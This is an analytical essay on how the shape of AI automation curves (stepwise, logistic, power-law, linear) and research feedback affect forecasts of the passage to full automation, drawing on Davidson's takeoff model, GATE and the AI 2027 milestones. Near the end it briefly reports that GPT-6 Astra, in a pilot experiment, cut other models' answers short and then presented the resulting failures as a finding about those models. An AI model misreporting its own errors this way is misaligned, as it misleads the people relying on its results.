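Apart from their flat stretches, the curves so far let AI take on tasks gradually as effective compute grows. A stepwise curve stays flat and then jumps, because a whole block of tasks shares one threshold. If block j contains a share w_j of all tasks and has its threshold at t_j on the log axis, then

f(x) = f₀ + the sum of w_j over all blocks with t_j at or below x

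The ten imaginary tasks A to J already included a small block, since F, G and H all became automatable at 10^31.

### How large a block has to be

In a stepwise curve, the jumps reflect something about the work itself and would remain however finely a programmer divided it. Davidson's curve isn't stepwise, because he interpolates between the 20% and 50% entries in his table, as he explains in the post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The small jumps in his simulation only approximate a slope and would shrink if he added more tasks.

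GATE's default line climbs from 10% to 100% over 5.9 OOMs. Suppose equal blocks replace the line, with their thresholds evenly spaced and the last one at T:

| Blocks | Share of tasks in each | OOMs between jumps | Time between jumps at half an OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1% | 0.07 | 7 weeks |
| 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 16 months |
| 3 | 30% | 2 | 4 years |
| 1 | 90% | – | – |

With ninety blocks, the curve is never more than one percentage point below the line, a difference few users of the model would notice. With three blocks, AI can automate only 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches 10^32.5, and the curve is 30 points below the line just before each jump. Large steps also distort Davidson's measure of the gap. The line reaches 20% about 5.3 OOMs before T, but the three-block curve doesn't reach 20% until 4 OOMs before T, when it jumps from 10% to 40%.

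In the limiting case, all the remaining tasks form a single block. AI can do only its first tasks until effective compute reaches T, and then it can do every task. Davidson's gap is zero, so AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks instantly, even if compute had grown by many orders of magnitude beforehand without making any more tasks automatable. A forecast with only one threshold, like Cotra's main estimate, gives this same curve unless someone adds earlier points.

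### One missing ability

Large blocks could exist because many tasks need the same missing ability. Let g(x) be the share of tasks AI could do if it had the ability, q the fraction of tasks that need it, and b the effective compute at which AI acquires it. If the tasks that need the ability are otherwise no harder than the rest,

- f(x) = (1 − q) × g(x) below b
- f(x) = g(x) from b onwards

The jump at b is q × g(b). For example, if 60% of tasks need the ability and AI acquires it when g is 50%, the share of automatable tasks jumps from 20% to 50%. The later AI acquires the ability, the larger the jump, because by then AI meets the other requirements of more tasks.

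Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, described a belief of this kind in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). When the project began in 2024, his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things other than "long-horizon agency", the ability to keep making progress on a task over many steps, and that developers mainly had to train that one ability. By December 2025, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo considered limitations in two other abilities especially plausible, continual learning (learning on the job) and learning from little data.

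He also doubted that AI needed either ability to automate most AI research. A company could regularly update a model with what all its deployed copies had learned, or give it a huge store of files to consult. If such workarounds suit some tasks better than others, the tasks won't all become automatable at once.

For many tasks to become automatable at once, an ability also has to arrive suddenly, or the tasks have to need about the same amount of it. Reliability over long projects doesn't fit either condition well. Suppose any failed step ruins a task. To succeed 90% of the time, AI can fail at about 1% of steps in a ten-step task, but only about 0.01% in a thousand-step task. If error rates fall smoothly as effective compute grows, AI becomes able to do these tasks gradually, from shortest to longest.

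Davidson's point about horizon length has the same weakness. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for, he says the gap would exceed 5 orders of magnitude if training with a horizon of seconds were enough to automate 20% of tasks but automating all of them required a horizon of months. A gap that wide would produce a long plateau only if few tasks needed a horizon of an hour or a day.

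His definition of "readily" suggests smaller blocks. If a firm can't easily reorganise a job around AI that does half of it, the firm can't readily automate that half. Every task in the job then becomes readily automatable at the threshold of the hardest one. The hardest task differs from job to job, so the share of automatable tasks rises in many steps, each the size of an occupation.

Davidson's post also lists eight features that make tasks easier for AI, including plentiful training data, answers that are easy to check and mistakes that do little harm. Tasks that share a feature may become automatable together. But a task can have or lack each feature, which makes 256 combinations possible, so a big step requires one feature to matter far more than the others.

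### One new method

A new method could also make many tasks automatable at once. The unnamed reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* wouldn't have been shocked if another trick like chain-of-thought prompting "just pushes us rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer considered it a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency cannot capture.

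*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains why such measures might miss it. Researchers usually ask how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old one's performance. They could also ask how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new one. If the old algorithm could never match the new one, the second answer is infinite, even if the first is modest.

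A model based on effective compute can't represent such a discovery well, because it applies every gain in efficiency to all tasks. In Davidson's table, going from 20% to 50% automation takes 1.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute, so a discovery that made only those tasks automatable would count as a fiftyfold gain for harder tasks too. Adding a step to the curve avoids this, but it ties the jump to a level of compute rather than to the discovery that caused it.

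Davidson found the specific arguments for discontinuities unconvincing. He put the probability of a "substantial" one around the human range at about 6%, where "substantial" means more than ten years of progress, at previous rates, in a single jump. Ten years at half an OOM per year is 5 OOMs, which is more than his best guess for the entire gap. His 6% is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a smaller jump, such as one from 20% to 50% of tasks.

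Evidence since then only partly supports the reviewer. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024 and suggests that companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning may be the reason. If so, a new way of training made the time horizon grow faster but did not make it jump.

### Gradual improvement can still produce a steep curve

Mertens and colleagues looked directly for sudden change. They contrast "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves on most tasks at once. Their results fit a rising tide. AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, and newer models were better by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

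However, the share of tasks AI can automate can rise quickly even if AI improves gradually on each task. To count tasks as automatable, a modeller has to set a minimum success rate, and many tasks can pass it at around the same time. In the study, the length of task that AI could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Nearly all the tasks took people between six minutes and five days, a range of about ten doublings. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, nearly all of them would pass any chosen minimum within two to three years, so the automatable share would rise steeply, though not in a single step.

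The study also can't rule out a block of tasks that depend on long-horizon agency. Every task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the researchers told the models to answer in at most 700 words. This excluded work that involves navigating software or going back and forth with colleagues, where such a block would most likely be.

### Averaging over unknown jumps

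The forecaster who updated Davidson's model in early 2025 accepts that automation will be somewhat lumpy but sees no good reason to expect any particular pattern of lumps. The forecaster argues that modellers who don't know where the breakthroughs and plateaus will be should leave them out and treat the smooth curve as an approximation.

This is a good argument against drawing a jump at, say, 10^33 FLOP. How closely the actual path will follow the smooth curve depends on the number of blocks. Suppose the 90% of tasks on GATE's climb fall into n equal blocks, and each block's threshold is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap. For every n, the expected curve is then the same straight line as for a single shared threshold. Halfway across the gap, the expected share is 55%, with a standard deviation of 45/√n percentage points. With ninety blocks this is about 5 points, so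 almost any path stays near the average, but with three blocks it is 26 points.

Using the average also gives wrong answers when the effect of automation isn't proportional to the share of tasks. Suppose AI is equally likely to be able to do 10% or 90% of research tasks. The average is 50%, for which METR's formula, 1/(1 − f), gives an uplift of 2. But the uplifts for 10% and 90% are 1.1 and 10, which average 5.6. A modeller who is unsure about the jumps should therefore run the simulation on many different stepped curves and average the results. Davidson's 10,000 simulations vary the size of the gap but keep the curve continuous. He afterwards added about ten percentage points, by judgement, to the probability of going from 20% to 100% in less than a year, mainly to allow for jumps.

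The forecaster suggests representing a sudden takeoff with a very small gap, such as 1 OOM of effective compute between automating 1% and 100% of tasks. This works for one big jump at the end, but not for an early jump followed by a plateau, which would resemble the bout-of-automation scenario in Korinek and Suh.

The forecaster also expects sampling different points on the curve to show its general shape. That works for a smooth curve, but points on a flat stretch give almost no information about how far away the next jump is or how large it will be.

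### Milestones in place of a task share

Some forecasters do without a task share and describe progress as a series of named milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, which accompanied AI 2027, has four:

- A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but 30 times faster. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute.
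- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including choosing experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the company's median researcher, by a factor of two on a log scale.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

Each milestone has a multiplier for the speed of algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, with no increase in training compute, and then shorten this time according to the multiplier.

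The multiplier doesn't jump at each milestone but rises exponentially between them. The last two columns show how much this matters, using the central estimates:

| Milestone | Speed multiplier | Years to the next milestone for people alone | Months with AI, if the multiplier jumps | Months with AI, if it rises exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
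| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | – |

With true steps, going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take almost two years. Assuming an exponential rise between the milestones instead cuts this by more than half, to about ten months, which is close to the forecast's median of roughly a year.

The multipliers are also uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24. They thought 417 was too high and settled on 25.

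With milestones, a forecast can include obstacles other than compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for AI. They give a 25% chance that the missing skills require new training environments but no additional compute, a 30% chance that they require both, and a 30% chance that they require solving a scientific problem, such as how to learn from less data. An automation curve can place the two milestones at the same threshold or different ones, but it can't show that reaching the second depends on solving a scientific problem.

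However, the scheme doesn't link its milestones to the wider economy. A superhuman coder can do all the coding in AI research, but its definition doesn't cover what share of legal or medical work it can do, so an economist couldn't use it to calculate output or wages. The scheme includes other occupations only at the last milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that extending superintelligent research skills to every other field requires about half as large an advance as going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher.

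The companion forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive interpolated between the AI of the time and that milestone, and it gave AI too much credit for speeding up research in between. A bug caused half of the excess speed-up, and the choice of interpolation method caused the rest. The forecast also ignored diminishing returns to research. The AI Futures Project's later model moved the median-parameter date from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those roughly five years came from AI giving less help with research before the milestone. The later model simulates coding ability and research taste continuously and uses the milestones only to mark when they reach a given level.

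## How the shape of the curve changes the passage to full automation

An automation curve gives dates only when a model combines it with the growth rate of effective compute. If AI helps develop better AI, that rate depends on how much AI can already do, so the shape of the curve affects how long the passage to full automation takes.

### From a curve to a crossing time

Let g be the growth of effective compute in OOMs per year. Then

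rise in the automated share per year = threshold density × g

With GATE's default slope of 15 percentage points per OOM and growth of half an OOM per year, AI gains 7.5 points a year.

Feedback makes g depend on the share f that AI can do. Crossing a short stretch dx of the log axis takes dx/g(f(x)) years, and adding up all the stretches in the gap gives

crossing time = ∫ dx / g(f(x))

Davidson describes his estimate as distance divided by average speed. The integral is the same calculation with a speed that changes along the way.

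If effective compute grows at a constant rate g of 1 OOM per year, going from 20% to full automation takes four years on any curve that puts 4 OOMs between them. The shape of the curve determines when AI can automate 50% or 80% of tasks, but it affects the date of full automation only if automation feeds back into g.

### Why automating half the work can double the speed

METR's formula for uplift, 1/(1 − f), is a convenient way to calculate how much faster research goes when AI can do a fraction f of the tasks. When AI can do half of all research tasks, people move to the other half and research goes twice as fast, provided AI labour is abundant enough to keep up.

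It can't go faster than that if the tasks are strict complements, meaning that extra output on one task is useless without matching output on all the others. A thousand more AI programmers would achieve nothing if the project couldn't continue until people chose the next experiment. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the same rule as a limit on overall speed. If some fraction of the work can't be sped up, then speeding up the rest without limit multiplies the overall speed by at most one over that fraction.

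The multiplier depends on the people AI replaces moving to other tasks. If they stayed where they were, those other tasks would go no faster, and if the tasks were strict complements, there would be no speed-up.

With weaker complements, plentiful AI output on some tasks partly makes up for scarce human output on others. The general formula for unlimited AI labour is

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

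where ρ is a negative number that gets closer to zero as tasks become easier to substitute for one another. Moving people contributes the 1 in the exponent and abundant AI contributes the −1/ρ. For strict complements ρ is minus infinity, which leaves 1/(1 − f). In a footnote to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives −0.5 as his best guess, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks would then multiply output by as much as 8, and automating three quarters by as much as 64.

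Davidson treats 1/(1 − f) as the minimum effect, because it applies even if AI only matches the amount people now produce on each remaining task. The effect in his model falls between the two limits, depending on how many copies of the AI the available compute can run.

### Five curves across the same gap

Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at the start and all of them 4 OOMs later, counting 99% as all for curves that never finish. Without any help from AI, effective compute would grow by 1 OOM per year, close to METR's estimate of 1.1 for early 2026. With the multiplier for strict complements, g is 1/(1 − f), so

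crossing time = ∫ (1 − f(x)) dx

The time to cross the gap is the area between the curve and the 100% line, so it depends only on the curve's average height across the gap. A straight line from 20% to 100% has an average height of 60%, so crossing takes 40% of four years, or 1.6 years.

| Curve | Average share across the gap | Years from 20% to 50% | Years for the whole crossing | Days from 90% to 99% |
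|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 82% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 30 |
| Logistic | 73% | 0.61 | 1.07 | 23 |
| Straight line | 60% | 0.98 | 1.60 | 9 |
| Davidson's table | 58% | 1.11 | 1.69 | 8 |
| One late step | 20% | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |

Curves that automate more tasks early in the gap cross it sooner, because automation speeds up progress while most of the gap remains. Most of the variation comes before AI can automate 50% of tasks. Among the four gradual curves, the time from 20% to 50% varies by a factor of four, while the time from 50% to full automation varies only between 0.45 and 0.62 years. The late step has the same gap but gets almost no benefit from feedback, because AI can automate only 20% of tasks until the end of the gap, which keeps effective compute growing at 1.25 OOMs per year.

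The power law's estimate of 0.72 years is probably too short. Under a power law, going from 20% to 99% within 4 OOMs requires AI to automate more than half of all tasks in the first OOM, which few people would expect.

Late-loaded curves are slower overall but more abrupt at the end. The next table shows how fast the automated share rises at three points in the crossing:

| Curve | Points per month at 20% | At 50% | At 90% |
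|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Logistic | 2.5 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| Straight line | 2.1 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| Davidson's table | 1.8 | 3.6 | 18.2 |

Under the power law, each additional order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute automates fewer new tasks, which exactly offsets the acceleration of compute, so the share of tasks AI can automate rises at a steady rate. Under the logistic, the share grows exponentially. Under the straight line, each OOM adds the same share of tasks while the OOMs arrive faster and faster, so the share accelerates without limit. In that last case, AI would gain 2 percentage points a month for a while and then take over the final tenth of all work in about nine days.

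Going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated takes 1.6 OOMs of effective compute on the logistic curve, compared with 0.45 on the straight line. If AI did not speed up research, this would take 19 months on the logistic and five on the straight line. With that feedback, the difference is two weeks, because AI is by then making research 10 to 100 times faster.

The straight-line result also explains a coincidence that Davidson notes between a toy model and his full simulation. In the toy model, which appears in a footnote, a traveller's speed is one divided by the distance left, so the traveller crosses the last 80% of the route 2.5 times faster than at a constant speed. In the simulation, AI's help cuts the best-guess crossing from about 12 years to 5, which is nearly the same ratio. The toy model is equivalent to the straight-line case, because on a straight line the distance left is proportional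 to the tasks left, and 4 divided by 1.6 is also 2.5. The agreement with the simulation is partly luck, because the simulation allows a stronger multiplier than 1/(1 − f) but also includes diminishing returns to research, which work against it.

Doubling the gap doubles the crossing time for any given shape, so the crossing time varies by a factor of eight across Davidson's plausible range of 1 to 8 OOMs. Switching between the gradual curves changes it by a factor of 2.3. This supports his suspicion that the size of the gap matters more than the exact shape, as long as the curve has no large steps.

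### The average task sets the date

The area above the curve equals the average distance from the starting point to a task's threshold, counting zero for tasks that AI can already do. With this multiplier, AI therefore becomes able to do the hardest task when compute growing without AI's help would have covered that average distance.

For the straight line, a fifth of tasks are at distance zero and the rest average 2 OOMs away, so the overall average is 1.6 OOMs. At 1 OOM per year, this gives the 1.6 years in the table.

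The same reasoning shows why automation can finish even when the tail is endless. On the power law there is always a harder task, but harder tasks become rare so quickly that the average distance is finite. Going from 99% to full automation takes just over three days on the power law and two and a half on the logistic.

The calculation gives an infinite number of OOMs in three days because 1/(1 − f) has no upper limit, so the result is not a forecast. Real research is limited because experiments need chips and time, and factories need equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without any additional equipment could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold and raise world output about sixfold.

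If the speed-up has any cap, a curve that never reaches full automation at a finite amount of effective compute also never reaches it in a finite time. With a cap of 10, the power law takes about 11 weeks to go from 99% to 99.9%, another 11 weeks to reach 99.99%, and the same again for every further tenfold cut in the share of tasks left. With a cap of 100, each of these steps takes about eight days. Whether people would notice the difference between 99.99% and complete automation depends on the remaining tasks.

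A thick enough tail can also last forever without a cap. For example, the unautomated share could start at 80% and fall to 40% after 1 OOM, 20% after 3 and 10% after 7, so that each halving takes twice as many OOMs as the last. The average distance is then infinite, and with feedback every halving takes about 0.55 years. None of the models in the earlier sections has a tail this thick.

### Caps and weaker complements

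Both the cap and the degree of complementarity affect how much the shape matters. The table repeats the comparison with the speed-up limited to 10 or 2, and then with Davidson's exponent of 3 and no limit:

| Curve | Strict complements, no cap | Cap of 10 | Cap of 2 | Exponent of 3, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.72 years | 0.85 | 2.06 | 0.16 |
| Logistic | 1.07 | 1.17 | 2.15 | 0.33 |
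| Straight line | 1.60 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 0.51 |
| Davidson's table | 1.69 | 1.71 | 2.26 | 0.57 |
| One late step | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.05 |

A cap of 10 changes little, because it applies only once AI can do 90% of tasks. With a cap of 2, the gradual curves finish within about ten weeks of each other. Weaker complementarity widens the differences between curves. It speeds up every crossing, but the curves that are high early on gain most, and the slowest gradual curve takes 3.6 times as long as the fastest. The shape affects the end date only through feedback, so it matters more when the feedback is stronger.

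People who disagree about bottlenecks will therefore also disagree about whether the shape of the curve is worth studying. Almost any smooth curve will do for someone who thinks experiments will limit AI research to twice its current speed. But for someone who accepts Davidson's exponent of 3, the choice of curve determines whether the crossing to full automation takes two months or seven.

Diminishing returns complicate both positions. The calculations so far multiply the growth of effective compute by the speed-up, without adjusting for diminishing returns. In Davidson's model, software efficiency depends on cumulative research, and each doubling of that total produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If research effort doubles permanently, the cumulative total ends up twice as large as it would have been, and software ends up about 2.4 times as efficient. After that, software efficiency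 grows at its old rate again.

Between 20% and 99% automation, the multiplier for strict complements rises 80-fold. Through software alone, this increase eventually adds about 2.4 OOMs of effective compute, which is not enough to cross a 4-OOM gap. Hardware research could cover the rest because it has much better returns in Davidson's estimates, at about 5 doublings per doubling, though new chips take time to build. He warns that the simple multiplier is roughly right for a narrow gap but could significantly overestimate the pace of research for a wide one. The times in the tables are best used to compare curves, not to make forecasts.

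### One curve for research and another for the economy

The comparison also assumes that the tasks that speed up AI development follow the same curve as those that define the crossing. But in Davidson's model, research tasks are easier to automate than economic tasks. He suggests that AI might be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of economic tasks.

On a straight line, that corresponds to a research curve 1 OOM ahead of the economy's. With the speed-up capped at 10, the economy then goes from 20% to 100% in about 1.0 year instead of 1.6. Davidson's simulations show a smaller effect of the same kind. Allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate cuts the economy's median crossing from about four years to three. The median crossing for research tasks takes longer, at 4.3 years, because it starts earlier, when AI is helping less.

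The feedback can also lag behind the curve, because AI speeds up research only once organisations use it and people have moved to other work. In GATE, a task can count as automatable while AI still needs an enormous amount of run-time compute to do it. If the benefits arrive 1 OOM after the threshold, the straight-line crossing takes 2.4 years instead of 1.6.

Davidson's simulations leave out delays in moving people to new tasks. He considers these delays important mainly if AI takes over whole jobs, because if it takes over parts of jobs, the workers are already in place to do the rest. In his overall judgement, he lengthened the simulated crossing times by about 30% to allow for such delays and for the effort of collecting training data.

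If AI can automate research tasks earlier than tasks in the wider economy, the final stage looks even more abrupt to people outside research. In the example, AI can do all research tasks when it can still do only 80% of the economy's tasks, so it becomes able to do the last 20% while progress is at its maximum speed. A study of ordinary workplaces might find a fairly straight curve and give little warning of how abrupt the final stage would be.

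### Output growth in GATE

AI in GATE doesn't do research, so the feedback comes from investment instead. AI raises output, which lets the planner invest more. GATE's simulations are therefore mainly useful for showing how quickly output grows when AI can do only some tasks.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that output growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires AI to be able to do roughly 50% to 70% of them. The announcement of *GATE* puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year, with growth accelerating most at high levels of automation.

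Potlogea and Ho had expected Baumol effects to hold back growth more. These effects occur when slow-growing activities take up an increasing share of an economy's spending. In *GATE*, they come from complementarity between tasks, which is set by the parameter ρ. The default ρ is −0.65, the midpoint of values derived from a range of empirical estimates, and the model allows values from −5 to −0.2.

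The speed-up formula suggests why the bottlenecks were weak. With abundant AI labour, its exponent is about 2.5 when ρ is −0.65 and 1.2 when ρ is −5. Lowering ρ makes tasks stricter complements, which removes the benefit of surplus AI output. But it cannot bring the exponent below 1, because by default people still move freely to the remaining tasks, and the benefit of that does not depend on ρ.

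Potlogea and Ho weaken growth further by turning on three optional features at once. One makes research spending less productive, another has investors face a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and the last prevents workers from changing tasks. Growth is then 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Preventing workers from changing tasks lowers the exponent from 2.5 to 1.5, so on its own it should remove about two fifths of the growth that each new task brings.

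These growth figures depend on the slope of GATE's line, even though Potlogea and Ho present them as results about the share of tasks. With abundant AI labour,

output growth from automation = labour's share × exponent × threshold density × g / (1 − f)

If labour's share is one half, which is Davidson's rough figure, GATE's slope and exponent make output grow by about 28% per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute at 30% automation. Output growth of 20% a year then requires effective compute to grow by about two thirds of an OOM per year. At 60% automation, output grows by 48% per OOM. The slope is the same, but each new task is a larger fraction of the tasks that remain.

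A different curve would give different output growth at the same share of automated tasks. In the five-curve comparison, the power law produces nearly four times as much output growth per OOM as the straight line at 30% automation, but only about half as much at 90%. With a late step, automation would add no output growth at 20%, and there would be no intermediate shares. The claim that growth exceeds 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks depends on the thresholds near 30%, and GATE has no measurements of those.

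The planner's foresight also weakens the link between the current share and the speed. The planner knows that full automation will be hugely valuable, so investment surges before AI does much. Potlogea and Ho find that the optimal investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. In effect, GATE's g depends on the part of the curve that lies ahead, so a late-loaded curve could still attract a lot of money. Davidson's investors respond only once AI can do 6% of tasks.

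Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's default numbers. They call its prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the gap between $25 trillion and actual investment suggests that the model leaves out something investors can see. The qualitative result, that growth can accelerate well before full automation, is more robust. It requires only that a fair number of thresholds lie in the lower half of the curve and that people can move to other work.

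### Does the shape move the date of full automation?

Two tests of Davidson's model seem to disagree about how much the shape of the curve matters. The forecaster who updated the model in early 2025 expected a smoother relationship between log compute and the automated share than the one in Davidson's table, tried it in a spreadsheet, and found that the date of full automation barely changed. The critic who rewrote the table found that reasonable changes to it could move early milestones, and sometimes the date of full automation, by years.

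The smoother curve changed the figures for the intermediate years but not the end date. The forecaster thought that the original table's figure of 10% for 2025 probably overstated how much AI research could be automated that year, and that its figures for 2027 and 2028 were probably too low.

The update's scenario spreadsheets use preset growth rates for compute and algorithms, and leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation. If the test of the curve's shape did the same, g was fixed for nearly the whole period, and the end date can't depend on the shape when g is fixed. In that case, the result comes from how the spreadsheet was set up and tells us little about the curve.

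The forecaster defends this simplification by arguing that AI contributes little until late. With feedback switched on in the updated model, effective compute grows by about 5 OOMs between 2022 and 2028, when AI can do about 85% of AI research. It then grows by about 10 OOMs in the two years around full automation. According to the forecaster, the overall pace barely increases in 2026 and 2027, even though AI can do half the research by the end of that period. That is a much smaller speedup than 1/(1 − f) would give. If this is right, the shape of the curve matters little, for the same reason as under a tight cap.

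The rule about the average task helps to reconcile the two tests, because the date of full automation depends on the average threshold across all tasks, while an early milestone depends only on its own threshold. Suppose compute grows by 1 OOM per year, and the thresholds of the easiest 20% of tasks all fall by 1 OOM while the others stay the same. AI can then do 5% of tasks about a year earlier. Full automation arrives only about ten weeks earlier, because the average threshold falls by just a fifth of an OOM.

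Both changes have a larger effect on timing when effective compute grows slowly. The critic used Davidson's original settings, under which effective compute takes two years or more to grow by an order of magnitude (OOM). In the update, it grows twelvefold a year, so an OOM takes about 11 months, and the same edit to the table shifts the timing less than half as much.

Even so, the rule doesn't explain everything the critic found. Davidson's preferred spacing of the easy tasks, which stretches the table below 20%, brought full automation forward by a little over two years. At half an order of magnitude per year, AI's help with research would explain about five months of that with strict complements, or about a year with an exponent of 3. Much of the rest probably comes from the surge of investment at wake-up, which also happens earlier with this spacing.

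Davidson finds that if T stays fixed, a wider gap makes the crossing slower but brings full automation sooner. Suppose T is 8 OOMs away and thresholds are spread evenly over the last 4. With strict complements and base growth of 1 OOM per year, full automation takes six years, including 1.3 for the crossing from 20%. If the thresholds are spread evenly over all 8 OOMs instead, the crossing takes 2.6 years, but full automation takes only four. The wider spread lowers the average threshold, so AI starts helping earlier.

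The critic objects that other things might not stay fixed in the real world. Whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make them stricter complements to the tasks AI can do. In one example, the critic widens the gap to 7 OOMs, lowers ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removes AI's ability to make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Full automation then comes later, not sooner. The example is a good reason not to treat the trade-off as a law, but much of the delay may come from removing the ability to think for longer, which Davidson estimates brings full automation forward by about five years.

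## What evidence can tell the curves apart

Suppose AI can do 5% of tasks at some level of effective compute and 10% with one more OOM. If the share keeps rising by 5 percentage points per OOM, AI can do every task after 18 more OOMs. A logistic through the same two points reaches 99% after about 9, and a share that doubles with each OOM reaches 100% after 3.3. Under a power law, each OOM automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. Going from 5% to 10% automated a nineteenth of the remaining 95%, so reaching 99% takes about 83 more OOMs.

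At METR's estimate of 1.1 OOMs per year, and without any feedback, full automation is 16 years away on the line, 8 on the logistic, 3 on the doubling curve and 76 on the power law. The table shows where the four curves go after the 10% point:

| Curve | 1 OOM later | 2 OOMs later | 3 OOMs later | 5 OOMs later | Slope at 50% (points per OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 14.7% | 19.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% | 2.7 |
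| Straight line | 15% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 5 |
| Logistic | 19.0% | 33.1% | 51.1% | 82.3% | 19 |
| Doubling | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 35 |

### The next point, the middle and the last tasks

A third measurement, one OOM later, would only separate the curves into two pairs. The line and the power law would both be near 15%, and the logistic and the doubling curve near 20%. A measurement one OOM after that would separate the logistic from the doubling curve. The line and the power law are still less than four percentage points apart after five OOMs, although one reaches 100% of tasks 65 OOMs before the other.

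Measurement error makes this harder. If each of the first two figures could be wrong by two percentage points, the true shares might be 3% and 12%, or 7% and 8%. The line would take 10 to 92 more OOMs and the logistic 4 to 49. Small errors in these low shares therefore matter as much as the choice of curve.

Scores on the flat bottom of an S-curve also contain little information about where the steep part begins. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed AI models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They suspect that their method overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because most models still score close to zero on them.

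The slope near 50% is much more informative because it differs thirteenfold between the power law and the doubling curve. With several data points, a modeller can also check which quantity changes by the same amount with every OOM: the share itself on a line, the logarithm of the share on a doubling curve, the log odds of the share on a logistic, or the logarithm of the unautomated share on a power law.

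A slope like this can be observed before the whole economy reaches 50%, because AI has already passed that point on some kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing research results, and had saturated it fifteen months later. If saturation means a 95% success rate, and effective compute grew by 1.1 OOMs per year, a logistic curve through these points has a k of about 3.1, twice the top of METR's range for AI research as a whole.

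That steepness probably reflects how similar the tasks are. In Ho and colleagues' model, each benchmark has its own S-curve, which is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. The whole economy mixes many kinds of work, so its curve should be flatter than a typical benchmark's.

Evidence about the hardest tasks arrives last. In the example, the line and the logistic both rise from 90% to 95% over one OOM of effective compute, so reaching 95% doesn't distinguish them. They separate over the next OOM, when the line reaches 100% and the logistic reaches 97.6%.

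Existing tests are poorly suited to measuring a difference that small. Ho and colleagues point out that some benchmarks contain many errors, which limit the highest possible score, so if models keep failing 3% of a benchmark, those questions could be either very hard or faulty. Tests can also run out of hard tasks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

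### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Plotting a point on the automation curve requires measuring what share of a fixed set of tasks AI can do. Recent studies come close in different ways, but some measure use or value instead of ability.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) directly measured how well six leading AI models could do five categories of Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The researchers graded the output on the criteria they would apply to a human employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

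This doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work, because Epoch AI would hand over a task only if the output met all the criteria. The unmet criteria may also be the harder ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

The two percentages could be far apart. If a task had ten independent criteria and AI met each with a probability of 65%, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, so 1.3% is probably too low, but the average score can still rise steadily for years before the share of completed tasks starts to rise quickly.

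Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing such tasks keeps the test challenging but would bias an automation curve. If researchers remove tasks once AI can do them, the measured share stays near zero however much AI improves.

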